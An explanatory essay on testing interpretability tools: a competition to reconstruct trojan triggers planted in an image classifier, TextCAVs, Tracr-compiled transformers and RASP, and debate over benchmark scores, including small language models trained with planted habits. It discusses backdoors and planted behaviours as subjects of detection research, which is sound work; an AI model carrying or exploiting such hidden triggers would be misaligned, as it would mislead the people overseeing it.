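Casper and colleagues opened the same trojaned network to other researchers in a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. According to its web page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition ran from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024 and offered $4,000 for the best new method that beat 49 per cent. Entrants submitted their code and ten pictures or captions for each of the twelve trojans, and the organisers showed the results to 100 people in the same kind of survey. Entrants could also win a further $1,000 for each of the four secret trojans, which they could look for by any method.

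The winning entry, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, set a new record on the benchmark. They built on the fine-tuned generator, which had scored 42 per cent in the original test. They added a penalty for patches that resembled the target label, which discourages the generator from drawing a small bullfrog when it should be drawing a smiley. They also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. A network that has learned to label forks as cicadas may start to confuse cicadas with other things that look like forks, and the clean network won't make those mistakes. Yun and colleagues used these confusions to choose among the patches for the natural-feature trojans.

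Moore and Shriver, of Carnegie Mellon University, and two colleagues came second. Their method, FEUD, also begins by making a patch and penalising any resemblance to the target label. A captioning program based on CLIP then describes the patch, and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, uses the patch and the caption to draw a cleaner picture. For the smiley, the caption was "there is a yellow object with a face on it". FEUD also recognised the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donut, and described the sandwich as a hamburger with lettuce and tomato. It described the strawberry only as a piece of fruit with a bite taken out of it, and it missed the apple.

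FEUD's captions for the four style trojans were all wrong. For jellybeans, it described a dog sitting in a basket with a cake, and for elephant skin, a plate of food with bananas. In the last step, a diffusion model draws what the caption describes, so a wrong caption can produce a clear, realistic picture unrelated to the trigger. Such a picture risks misleading people more than the original patch, which would at least have looked doubtful.

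TextCAVs, which finished third, produces words instead of pictures. It adapts a method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) for testing whether a network is sensitive to a concept, such as stripes. An analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations in one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations, and the direction perpendicular to this boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV, for stripes. If moving the activations in that direction raises the score for "zebra", the network is sensitive to stripes when it identifies zebras.

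Collecting photographs for every concept takes time, and someone looking for an unknown trigger might need to try thousands of concepts. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) gets the vector from a word alone, using CLIP, which represents both words and pictures as lists of numbers. The researchers run a set of pictures through CLIP and the network under test, then train a linear map *h* that converts CLIP's numbers for a picture into the network's activations for the same picture. The network cannot take words as input, so they have no matching activations for words. They therefore train a second map in the opposite direction and require that a word's numbers come back nearly unchanged after going through both. Once trained, *h* can convert CLIP's numbers for "fork" into a direction in the network's activations.

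The method uses the layer before the output, from which the network calculates the score for each label as a weighted sum. If **w** is the list of weights for "cicada" and **t** is CLIP's list of numbers for the word "fork", the network's sensitivity is

*S* = **w** · *h*(**t**).

This calculation needs no pictures, so a user can test a new word as soon as they think of it. For the competition, Angus Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class, then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean network was. This comparison removes words such as "frog", which should raise the score for "bullfrog" in any network. Both TextCAVs and the winning entry relied on a clean network, which an engineer might not have.

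The fourth entry, Prototype Generation, tested something close to Filan's worry that searching for whatever makes a network answer "dog" will just produce a picture of a dog. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow changed the pixels of a picture directly, with few restrictions on how it could look, so that the result would reflect what the network had learned rather than what an image generator tends to draw. Their usual method maximised the score for the target label, but the label's ordinary features tended to obscure the trojans, so they switched to a different objective and rewarded variety among the pictures. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary features still tended to dominate.

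### Guessing the secret trojans

Five entrants tried to identify the four secret triggers. The fifth was Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used SNAFUE. The table gives their guesses as Casper and colleagues report them, with the wrong ones in italics.

| Method | Spoon (network answers "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues' generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
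| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

This test was harder than the surveys because entrants had to name the trigger without a list of options, but it was also easier because they knew their own methods well and could follow up promising results. Two entries identified all four secret triggers. Prototype Generation came last in the main competition, but its inventors identified three of the four. Casper had said that people familiar with the tools would probably do better than the survey participants. These results are consistent with that, although four trojans are too few to establish it.

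Two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses seem to reflect the weakness it showed with the elephants. A barrel is shaped like a drum, and boxing gloves go with punching bags. An ordinary ImageNet network might well respond to both, so these guesses could be partly right about the network even though they missed the trojan. The Christmas tree guess was close in a different way, because a Christmas tree is a plant and often stands in a pot.

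By the end of the competition, several methods had helped people rediscover patch and natural-feature trojans, but none had worked for style trojans. Casper and colleagues suggested that current techniques may be bad at reconstructing styles, or that styles may be too hard for survey participants to recognise even in a good reconstruction. One way to separate these explanations would be to show people pictures actually repainted in the style of jellybeans and ask them the same question. If they still chose the wrong option, the survey would be much of the problem.

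### After the competition

Nicolson and colleagues then used TextCAVs on a planted fault in medical imaging. They trained a ResNet-50 to identify conditions in chest X-rays, including atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung. For a second, biased network, they removed from the training data every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. All the remaining patients with atelectasis had a device, so the network could use devices as a shortcut for identifying the condition.

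The researchers took 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports and ranked them by how strongly each one pushed the networks towards each diagnosis. Of the biased network's top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 mentioned support devices, compared with 13 of the ordinary network's. Only 4 per cent of the biased network's top sentences related to atelectasis itself, compared with 56 per cent of the ordinary network's. A test set with the same bias would have hidden the problem, because the biased network scored 0.81 for atelectasis on such a set but only 0.68 on the ordinary one, using a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

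TextCAVs also produced some odd results for the ordinary network. For example, a sentence about a fractured wire in the breastbone ranked among the top five for "no finding". Nicolson and colleagues could not tell whether the network really used such features, whether the map from CLIP was inaccurate, or whether the gradients were noisy. They knew to look for the planted bias, but a user who saw only the ordinary network's list, which included 13 sentences about devices, might reasonably suspect the same bias there.

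The competition page lists no results on the twelve trojans after March 2024. Research on reconstructing triggers has continued, at least partly on other tests. *DISTIL* (2025) uses a diffusion model, guided by the network under test, to generate possible triggers without using any of the network's training data. It reports up to 7.1 per cent higher accuracy than alternative methods at telling trojaned networks from clean ones on BackdoorBench, a benchmark from security research. A method can do this well even if nobody can recognise the triggers it produces.

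## The case for testing tools on compiled transformers

Casper and colleagues knew which triggers they had planted in their network, but not how the network recognised them or what else would produce the same answers. In January 2023, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing interpretability tools on transformers built by their compiler, Tracr. It calculates a transformer's weights from a short program, so researchers know what every part of the model does.

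### An answer key for the whole model

Lindner and colleagues explain their motivation by comparing an interpretability tool to a microscope lens. Someone who points a new lens at a familiar coin knows that any distortion comes from the lens. With an ordinary network, it is harder to separate the tool's errors from the network's oddities, as the TextCAVs researchers found with their X-ray network.

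Researchers already had two partial substitutes for a model whose workings are fully known. The first was a planted clue, which Yang and Kim, Adebayo's group and Zhou's group had used in image classifiers. Lindner and colleagues object that a planted clue gives only part of a model a known interpretation, and that this work covered only convolutional image classifiers, which are built differently from transformers. For example, when Adebayo's group trained a network on images of dogs against bamboo backgrounds, the researchers knew that the background mattered, but not which layers detected the bamboo. The second substitute was a circuit already traced in a trained model. Such circuits are more realistic, but they take a lot of work to find, and even a careful account can prove incomplete, as happened with induction heads.

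In a compiled model, every weight comes from the program or from the compiler's fixed rules. A tester can therefore catch a tool's false claims as well as its omissions. If a tool reports that a layer matters but the compiler left that layer empty, the tool is wrong. The trojan benchmark rarely allows such a firm conclusion, because an unexpected answer might describe something the network learned from its ordinary training images.

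### A programming language for transformers

Tracr's programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced it in *Thinking Like Transformers* as a simple way to describe what a transformer can compute. Researchers already used finite state machines as a simple model of recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. A transformer processes all the tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers, and RASP allows only operations that fit this structure.

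The basic unit of RASP is the sequence operation, or s-op, which takes in a sequence and returns another of the same length. Two s-ops, `tokens` and `indices`, are built in. For the input "hey", `tokens` returns [h, e, y] and `indices` returns the positions, [0, 1, 2].

Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using any other position. For "hey", `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3], and `tokens == "e"` gives [false, true, false]. These operations correspond to a transformer's MLP layers.

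A program has to use `select` and `aggregate` to move or combine information between positions. Together, they correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison. It compares every key with every query and returns a matrix of ones and zeros, called a selector. For example, `select(indices, indices, <)` makes each position select all the positions before it. For the input "hey", this gives the following matrix, where each row is a position that receives information and each column is a position that supplies it.

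| | h (0) | e (1) | y (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **h (0)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **e (1)** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **y (2)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

`aggregate` then takes a sequence of values and, for each row, averages the values in the selected columns. Suppose the values are `indices + 1`, or [1, 2, 3]. The "h" selects nothing, so it receives a default value, here 0. The "e" selects only the first position and receives 1. The "y" selects the first two and receives (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. The result is [0, 1, 1.5].

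When a row selects just one position, `aggregate` copies that position's value, so it can also move letters. A program can reverse a word, turning "hey" into "yeh", by making each position select the one equally far from the other end.

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for tasks such as counting tokens, sorting and checking whether parentheses balance. They could work out from each program how many layers and attention heads a transformer would need to run it. To test these predictions, they trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks. The best transformer scored at least 99.5 per cent on seven tasks and 96 per cent on the other. When they removed one of the two layers from the transformers that reversed sequences, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 per cent. But sorting still worked with one layer fewer than the program required. The trained transformers seemed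 to have found a different method, counting how often each symbol appeared, which the limited alphabet made possible. A RASP program therefore shows that a transformer of a certain size can do a task, but a smaller one may be able to do it another way.

There is now some evidence that trained transformers can contain programs of this kind. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. When a transformer also worked on inputs longer than those in its training data, they often recovered a simple program from it. The models were small and the tasks were algorithmic or involved formal languages, so the result is weak evidence about large language models.

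Weiss and colleagues' software could work out which layer and head each operation belonged in, but they treated calculating the weights as "beyond the scope" of their work. Tracr calculates the weights.

### From program to weights in six steps

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`. At each position, it returns the fraction of tokens up to and including that one that are "x".

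```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The user gives Tracr the program, a vocabulary of possible tokens and a maximum input length. Tracr then goes through six steps.

1. It traces the program into a graph that records which results each operation needs. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and the output depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.
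2. It works out which values each variable might take. This is possible because the program has no randomness and the user has fixed the vocabulary and maximum length. `is_x`, for example, can only be 0 or 1. The list for a variable may include some values that never occur in practice.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of components that the researchers designed by hand. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block, and a `select` followed by an `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
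4. It assigns the components to layers. Each one has to come after everything it depends on, and attention layers have to alternate with MLP layers. Tracr does this with rules of thumb, so the model sometimes has more layers than it needs.
5. It gives every variable its own part of the residual stream and stacks the components in order.
6. It writes out the final weight matrices, merging components that share a layer.

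Tracr's middle steps use a language called Craft, in which each dimension of the residual stream has a name such as `tokens:x`. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language, which comes between an ordinary program and the machine code that a computer runs. The finished model is a standard decoder-only transformer, the type behind GPT models, except that it lacks layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in most trained transformers. Lindner and colleagues stress in the software's documentation that Tracr calculates the weights directly, without training.

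### How the weights represent values

By default, a compiled transformer stores a variable as a one-hot encoding, which has a separate dimension for each possible value. If the token is "a", the dimension `tokens:a` contains 1 and the other token dimensions contain 0. The alternative is a numerical encoding, which stores a number as the value of a single dimension. A program needs a numerical encoding to take averages, which are meaningful for numbers but not for letters.

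Each variable has its own dimensions throughout the model, so the variables occupy orthogonal subspaces and writing one never changes another. For `frac_prevs`, with the vocabulary a, b, c and x, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Five encode the position, and six encode the token, with one for each letter, one for the beginning-of-sequence marker and one for padding. One dimension always contains 1, and the last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Anyone can read the model's intermediate results directly from these dimensions. Trained transformers are rarely this tidy. To make their models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing them.

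MLP layers with one-hot inputs work as lookup tables. To calculate `is_x`, Tracr sets the weight from `tokens:x` to `is_x` at 1 and the weights from the other token dimensions at 0. The result is 1 when the token is "x" and 0 otherwise.

A function of two variables takes an extra step, because a weighted sum alone can't look up a combination of values. Tracr creates a hidden neuron for every pair of values. If *a* and *b* are the dimensions for the two values in a pair, the neuron calculates

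max(0, *a* + *b* − 1).

Each neuron outputs 1 if both values in its pair are present and 0 otherwise. The next set of weights then assigns the right output to each pair. Two variables with ten possible values each need 100 such neurons, so these lookup tables grow quickly. If the inputs are numerical, the MLP instead divides the range into intervals around the values that can occur and gives each interval its own output.

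Attention heads need more adjustment, because ordinary attention is never all or nothing. A head first gives each pair of positions a score. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score between receiving position *i* and supplying position *j*, the softmax function turns it into the weight

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢ₁) + exp(*s*ᵢ₂) + …].

The weights in each row add up to 1, and none is exactly zero. If selected positions scored 1 and the rest scored 0, a selected position would get only about 2.7 times the weight of an unselected one. Tracr therefore multiplies all the scores by 100, which raises that ratio to *e*¹⁰⁰. If a row selects *m* positions, each of them then gets a weight of almost exactly 1/*m*, which matches the average that `aggregate` should take.

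Another problem is that a row that selects nothing would have equal scores everywhere, so softmax would average over every position, as if the row had selected all of them. To avoid this, every input to a compiled transformer begins with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which has a score of ½ before scaling and 50 after it. If a row selects any ordinary token, that token scores 100 and gets about 5 × 10²¹ times as much weight as BOS. If the row selects none, the ordinary tokens all score 0, so BOS gets nearly all the weight and the head returns the default value. Lindner and colleagues chose this design for practical reasons, but they note that trained transformers sometimes use the first token similarly.

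### Running frac_prevs on "xacx"

The `frac_prevs` model has four layers, in the order attention, MLP, attention, MLP. The table shows what the residual stream contains as the model processes the input "xacx".

| | BOS | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, from the input | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `is_x`, after the first MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

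The input embedding writes the one-hot codes for the tokens and positions. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because Tracr's transformers have to start with one. The first MLP layer looks up each token and writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the token is "x".

The second attention layer runs the other two lines of the program. At the position of "c", the selector covers the first three letters, so they score 100. BOS scores 50, and the final "x" scores 0 because it comes later. The weights on "x", "a" and "c" are almost exactly 1/3 each. Their `is_x` values are 1, 0 and 0, so the head writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. At the last position, the selector covers all four letters and the result is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The second MLP layer does nothing, and the output step reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension: 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

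This gives the tester a precise answer key. The first MLP layer and the only active attention head perform all the computation between input and output, so a tool that found a role for either idle layer would be wrong. A tool would also be wrong if it reported that the model distinguishes "a" from "c", because replacing one with the other never changes the output.

### Counting and sorting

Many programs use the number of positions a selector has picked, which averages alone don't provide. RASP computes this number with an operation called `selector_width`. For "hello", if each position selects every position with the same letter, the widths are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

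Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head cannot simply count positions. Weiss and colleagues found a way around this, and Tracr uses an efficient version of it that relies on BOS. In this version, BOS has the same score as a selected token, so every position always selects it along with whatever the selector picks. If the selector picks *w* tokens, each selected position gets a weight of 1/(1 + *w*), including BOS. The head then averages a variable that is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, which gives

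*x* = 1/(1 + *w*).

An MLP layer recovers the count by calculating

*w* = 1/*x* − 1.

For an "l" in "hello", the head spreads its attention over BOS and the two "l"s. BOS gets a weight of 1/3, so *x* = 1/3 and *w* = 3 − 1 = 2. The MLP layer doesn't need to calculate reciprocals of arbitrary numbers, because *x* can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the maximum length limits how small it can get.

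With `selector_width`, a program can sort a list of different numbers in four lines. Lindner and colleagues call this program `sort_unique`.

```
smaller = select(tokens, tokens, <)
target = selector_width(smaller)
move = select(target, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(move, tokens)
```

A token's position in the sorted list, counting from 0, equals the number of tokens smaller than it. The table shows this calculation for the input [2, 4, 3, 1].

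| Token | Smaller tokens | Weight on BOS, *x* | Target position, *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

The first attention layer and the first MLP layer compute these targets. In the second attention layer, each position selects the token whose target matches it, so position 0 receives the 1, position 1 receives the 2, and so on, giving [1, 2, 3, 4]. The second MLP layer is again unused.

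The published paper prints the first line of this program with "<=" instead of "<". Every token would then count itself, so the targets would be one too high, position 0 would receive nothing, and the 4's target would be past the last position. DeepMind's (2022) library of example programs for Tracr uses "<", which gives the right targets. Anyone who uses these models as an answer key should start from the program that Tracr actually compiled.

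`sort_unique` fails if two tokens are equal, because both get the same target. For [2, 4, 1, 2], both 2s get position 1, and nothing goes to position 2. The library solves this by adding a small amount to each number depending on its position. With a maximum length of five, the four numbers become 2, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6. These are all different, so the program can put the original tokens in the right order, [1, 2, 2, 4].

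### What researchers could do with compiled models

Lindner and colleagues propose four uses for compiled models. The most direct is building test cases for interpretability tools, and eventually whole benchmarks. Their example is a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a feature from a model's activations at a given layer. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the model represents the feature at that layer, but the success is hard to interpret in a trained model.

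In the `frac_prevs` model, for example, a probe trained to detect whether the current token is "x" would succeed at the very first layer, because `tokens:x` already holds the answer. But the model doesn't write `is_x`, the variable it uses for the count, until the first MLP layer. A researcher would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probe's success that the model had already computed `is_x`.

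Researchers could also replace part of a trained model with a compiled part. If the model still works, their account of that part is probably adequate. The researchers who found Fourier transforms in the modular-addition transformer did something similar by hand, replacing some of its components with idealised versions. Lindner and colleagues note that this can even improve the model's performance, which they consider strong evidence for the explanation. Tracr produces only complete transformers, so someone would have to adapt it for this use. Lindner and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually build a library of programs that represent what the field understands about trained networks.

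Compiled models could also help researchers isolate a phenomenon from trained networks and study it in a model they otherwise understand. Lindner and colleagues tried this with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The fourth use is to build intuition. Someone who has followed `sort_unique` through its layers has a concrete idea of how attention can count, and might recognise the same method in a trained model. Lindner and colleagues caution that trained models may use a greater variety of algorithms.

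Another group had taken up the first of these proposals before the paper's final version appeared in November 2023, testing a circuit-discovery method on Tracr models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes RASP programs as an effective benchmark for the faithfulness of explanations, and mentions one collection of 121 programs and another of 86 with their compiled transformers.

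A compiler can also produce far more test cases than anyone could by tracing circuits in trained models. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated and compiled about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines. They then trained another transformer to recover a program from the weights of its compiled model. It reproduced 26 per cent of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73 per cent of the programs it wrote gave the same outputs as the originals.

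The true success rate at recovering mechanisms probably lies between these two figures. Matching outputs is too lenient a test, since two programs can reach the same answers in different ways. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, but only about 5 per cent were exact duplicates. Requiring identical code is too strict. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the original and decompiled programs differed only in that one took the absolute value of a count and the other replaced negative values with zero. A count is never negative, so the two lines do the same thing. Their lookup tables would be identical, and no tool could determine from the table which line the programmer wrote. The ground truth in a compiled model is the calculation the weights carry out, which may correspond to several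 programs.

Thurnherr and Riesen also doubt that RASP programs are as readable as people assume. They found it can take a person minutes to work out what even a 5- to 12-line program does. Their programs were random, though, and `frac_prevs` is much easier to follow because someone wrote it for a purpose. A more serious problem for their method is that the decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the models it could decompile. It also learned only from compiled weights, which look very different from trained ones.

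### What RASP and Tracr cannot express

Given "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Many of the components that researchers have found in such models make certain tokens somewhat more or less likely. A RASP program instead returns one definite value at each position. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gets closer to a language model with a variant called RASP-L, in which the last output value serves as the next token, but the program still doesn't indicate how likely other tokens are. Lindner and colleagues think that someone could extend RASP to cover probabilities, but Tracr does not do so.

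RASP's attention is also cruder than a trained transformer's. A selector either picks a position or ignores it, and all selected positions get equal weight. A trained attention head can put 70 per cent of its weight on one token and 20 per cent on another, and some algorithms may depend on such differences. Weiss and colleagues sketched an extension that would let a program score positions numerically and pick the highest.

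Tracr adds restrictions of its own. In RASP, a program can combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not". For example, Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting lists with duplicates selects, for each token, the tokens that are smaller, or equal but earlier in the list. Tracr rejects most such combinations, because a single attention head can't always carry them out.

The compiler can combine two selectors with "and" by adding their scores. A position that satisfies both gets 2, and a position that satisfies only one gets 1. Giving BOS a score of 1½ then makes the head ignore everything below 2. Lindner and colleagues corrected the paper after a reader pointed this out on LessWrong, the forum where they had announced Tracr.

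"Or" is harder because a position that satisfies both selectors should get the same weight as one that satisfies only one, but their scores are 2 and 1. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so the position with the higher score takes practically all the weight. Lindner and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, no other choice of scores solves this problem when the two selectors use separate variables.

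A programmer can get around the restriction by combining variables into pairs, then writing a single comparison for the pairs. But if two variables have 20 possible values each, encoding every pair takes 400 dimensions. Lindner and colleagues decided against automating this workaround, partly because the extra MLP blocks would break the simple correspondence between selectors in the program and heads in the model. They still compiled programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks, after rewriting a few of the programs.

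Most language models use causal attention, in which each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. By default, every position in a RASP program can use the whole input, and `sort_unique` depends on this because the first position may need a number from the end of the list. Tracr has a setting for causal attention, but some programs give wrong answers with it, while `frac_prevs` works with or without it.

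The compiler can also fail. Thurnherr and Riesen found that it sometimes gives an error on a valid program and that it incorrectly compiles some programs that average numbers over several positions. They filtered out both kinds of program. Before using a compiled model as ground truth, a researcher should therefore run the program and the model on the same inputs to check that they agree.

An improved compiler could remove many of these limits, but someone would still have to write the program. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, since nobody can do so in any programming language. People don't know how to program most of the skills that make language models worth interpreting, which is why Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as only a minimum bar for a tool.

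## The case against treating these benchmarks as a scoreboard

Researchers in most of machine learning can measure progress with a score, such as the number of ImageNet pictures a classifier gets right, and they soon give up on ideas that never raise it. In 2025, the researcher Zach Furman argued that this lets them work fast, with weak statistics, and still end up with methods that work. Interpretability has no such score. In Furman's view, heat maps, studies of single neurons and sparse autoencoders (which break a network's activations down into a few features from a large learned list) each attracted a lot of enthusiasm and then stalled, and later work showed that much of the insight was noise or held only in selected cases.

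Furman and other sceptics value models with known answers, such as compiled transformers and networks with planted trojans, but they doubt that a high score on these models means a tool will work on ordinary networks. Several people who build these tests share that doubt.

### Realism or certainty

Furman's main argument is a dilemma about how to make the test model. If researchers train it realistically, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to use a particular algorithm, they have to ask whether real networks learn anything like that algorithm, and whether the forcing made the model unusual in other ways.

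When a network is trained realistically, knowing its task is not enough to know its mechanism. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from the features that influence the model's prediction. In the X-ray example, cancer determines the correct label, but the network may rely on the hospital's timestamp. An accurate explanation has to describe what the network relies on, but dataset designers directly control only what makes a label correct.

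This matters less for claims about behaviour than for claims about mechanism. Casper and colleagues only asked participants to name the trigger, so participants needed to know that the smiley caused the answer "bullfrog", but not which layers detected it.

Lindner and colleagues ran into the dilemma when they tried to make their compiled models more realistic. They used training to compress the sorting model into a smaller residual stream. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but it seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiler had given every possible position its own dimension. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly.

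There is now direct evidence that the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easily tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave unusually. They planted three harmless habits in small language models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within 6 percentage points of the comparison version's.

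Six of the seven methods added the habit to a finished model, which is how researchers normally make model organisms. For the seventh, the researchers went back to a late stage of the model's original training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and altered some pairs to fit the habit. This is closer to how a model might pick up a habit by accident.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried four tools on the models, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Versions that behaved alike often differed greatly in how easily the tools revealed the habit. The more realistic version was often among the hardest to interpret, and models that had learned a habit by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easy or hard across habits,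 tools and models. These were small models with simple habits, but the result is a serious problem for ranking tools, because a tool's score depends partly on how someone happened to build the test model.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get both realism and certainty by training small transformers to follow known circuits. One of them replied to Furman that models with known answers make the problem more manageable, because researchers can concentrate on making one sufficiently realistic model organism instead of guarding against every possible source of error. The same researcher still found it plausible that better-made versions could drive progress.

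Furman agreed with much of this. He considered work on known answers very valuable and did not think the dilemma was impossible to solve. But he did not think anyone could simply raise a tool's score on InterpBench, as developers do with ordinary language model benchmarks, and trust that the tool was getting better. Both would test tools on models with known answers, and their fairly narrow disagreement is over how much ordinary scientific caution a good score can replace.

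Another participant in the discussion made a more basic objection. If a good interpretability tool is one that helps people predict what a network will do, then running the network is already a perfect method. Running it works only for inputs people have thought of, so the objection is much weaker against the trojan benchmark than against tests in which people predict a network's behavior on ordinary data.

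### What neuroscience methods missed in a microprocessor

Furman and the InterpBench author both drew on *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. Engineers completely understand the chip, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. An earlier project had photographed its silicon through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running video games, so Jonas and Kording could record or change any transistor. Neuroscientists cannot do this with every cell in a human brain.

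Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using small stores called registers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The researchers recorded the chip as it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and checked whether standard methods from neuroscience led towards this explanation.

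They began with the equivalent of brain lesions, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 186 each stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that happened to matter for that game, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors. Interpretability researchers who remove parts of a network to see which tasks suffer could easily make the same mistake.

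Neuroscientists also look for cells whose activity varies with a property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording compared the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen with how often each transistor switched on. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, but none of the five they presented was directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

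They also used Granger causality to test whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

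Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six underlying patterns. Some of these matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings were correct, but they explained very little about how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording also chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. A neuroscientist might make the same choice with brain data and have no way to discover how little the patterns revealed.

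Furman used the study to warn that respectable methods can produce convincing stories that miss how a system works. The InterpBench author pointed out that Jonas and Kording had also recommended a remedy, testing methods on complicated systems that people already understand. They asked how anyone could expect a method to work on the brain if it could not handle a simple processor.

The study supports both readings, but Jonas and Kording did not use it to rank or score the methods. They compared each result with what they knew about the chip and worked out why it was misleading. They also identified weaknesses in their own experiment. For example, controlling exactly which instructions the chip was running would have made the lesions more informative, so part of the failure came from the choice of games and not from the methods.

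*Position* (2026), a paper on studying how networks change during training, notes that sparse autoencoders share the heat maps' weakness of giving plausible interpretations of untrained networks. Furman advised researchers to ask where they could be fooling themselves and what concrete test would reveal it. Lee and colleagues similarly argue that an interpretability claim should be possible to disprove, hold up when others repeat the work, and predict something new. They judged that none of four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, currently meets all three requirements.

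Their example is a neuron that responds to sentences about doctors in a dataset where every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. Nobody can tell from that dataset whether the neuron detects doctors or men. A tool could score perfectly on it with the wrong explanation, and only sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs would expose the mistake.

### Tasks that a short program could solve

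In his 2023 series of blog posts, Casper objected that researchers studying circuits mostly chose problems with trivial solutions. A person could easily guess how a network might solve such a problem, then look for evidence of that mechanism. But people use neural networks mainly for problems they don't know how to program, so he expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to involve mechanisms that nobody would easily guess. He also noted that researchers seldom explained why they had chosen a particular task, which made it hard to rule out that they had picked tasks on which their methods worked.

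The objection applies directly to Tracr, because every compiled transformer starts with a program. Random programs, like those Thurnherr and Riesen compiled, are harder to guess, but they are still short. The trojan benchmark avoids part of the problem. Its planted rule is simple, but the network has to recognise a smiley or a fork in a photograph without a program that someone wrote for the task.

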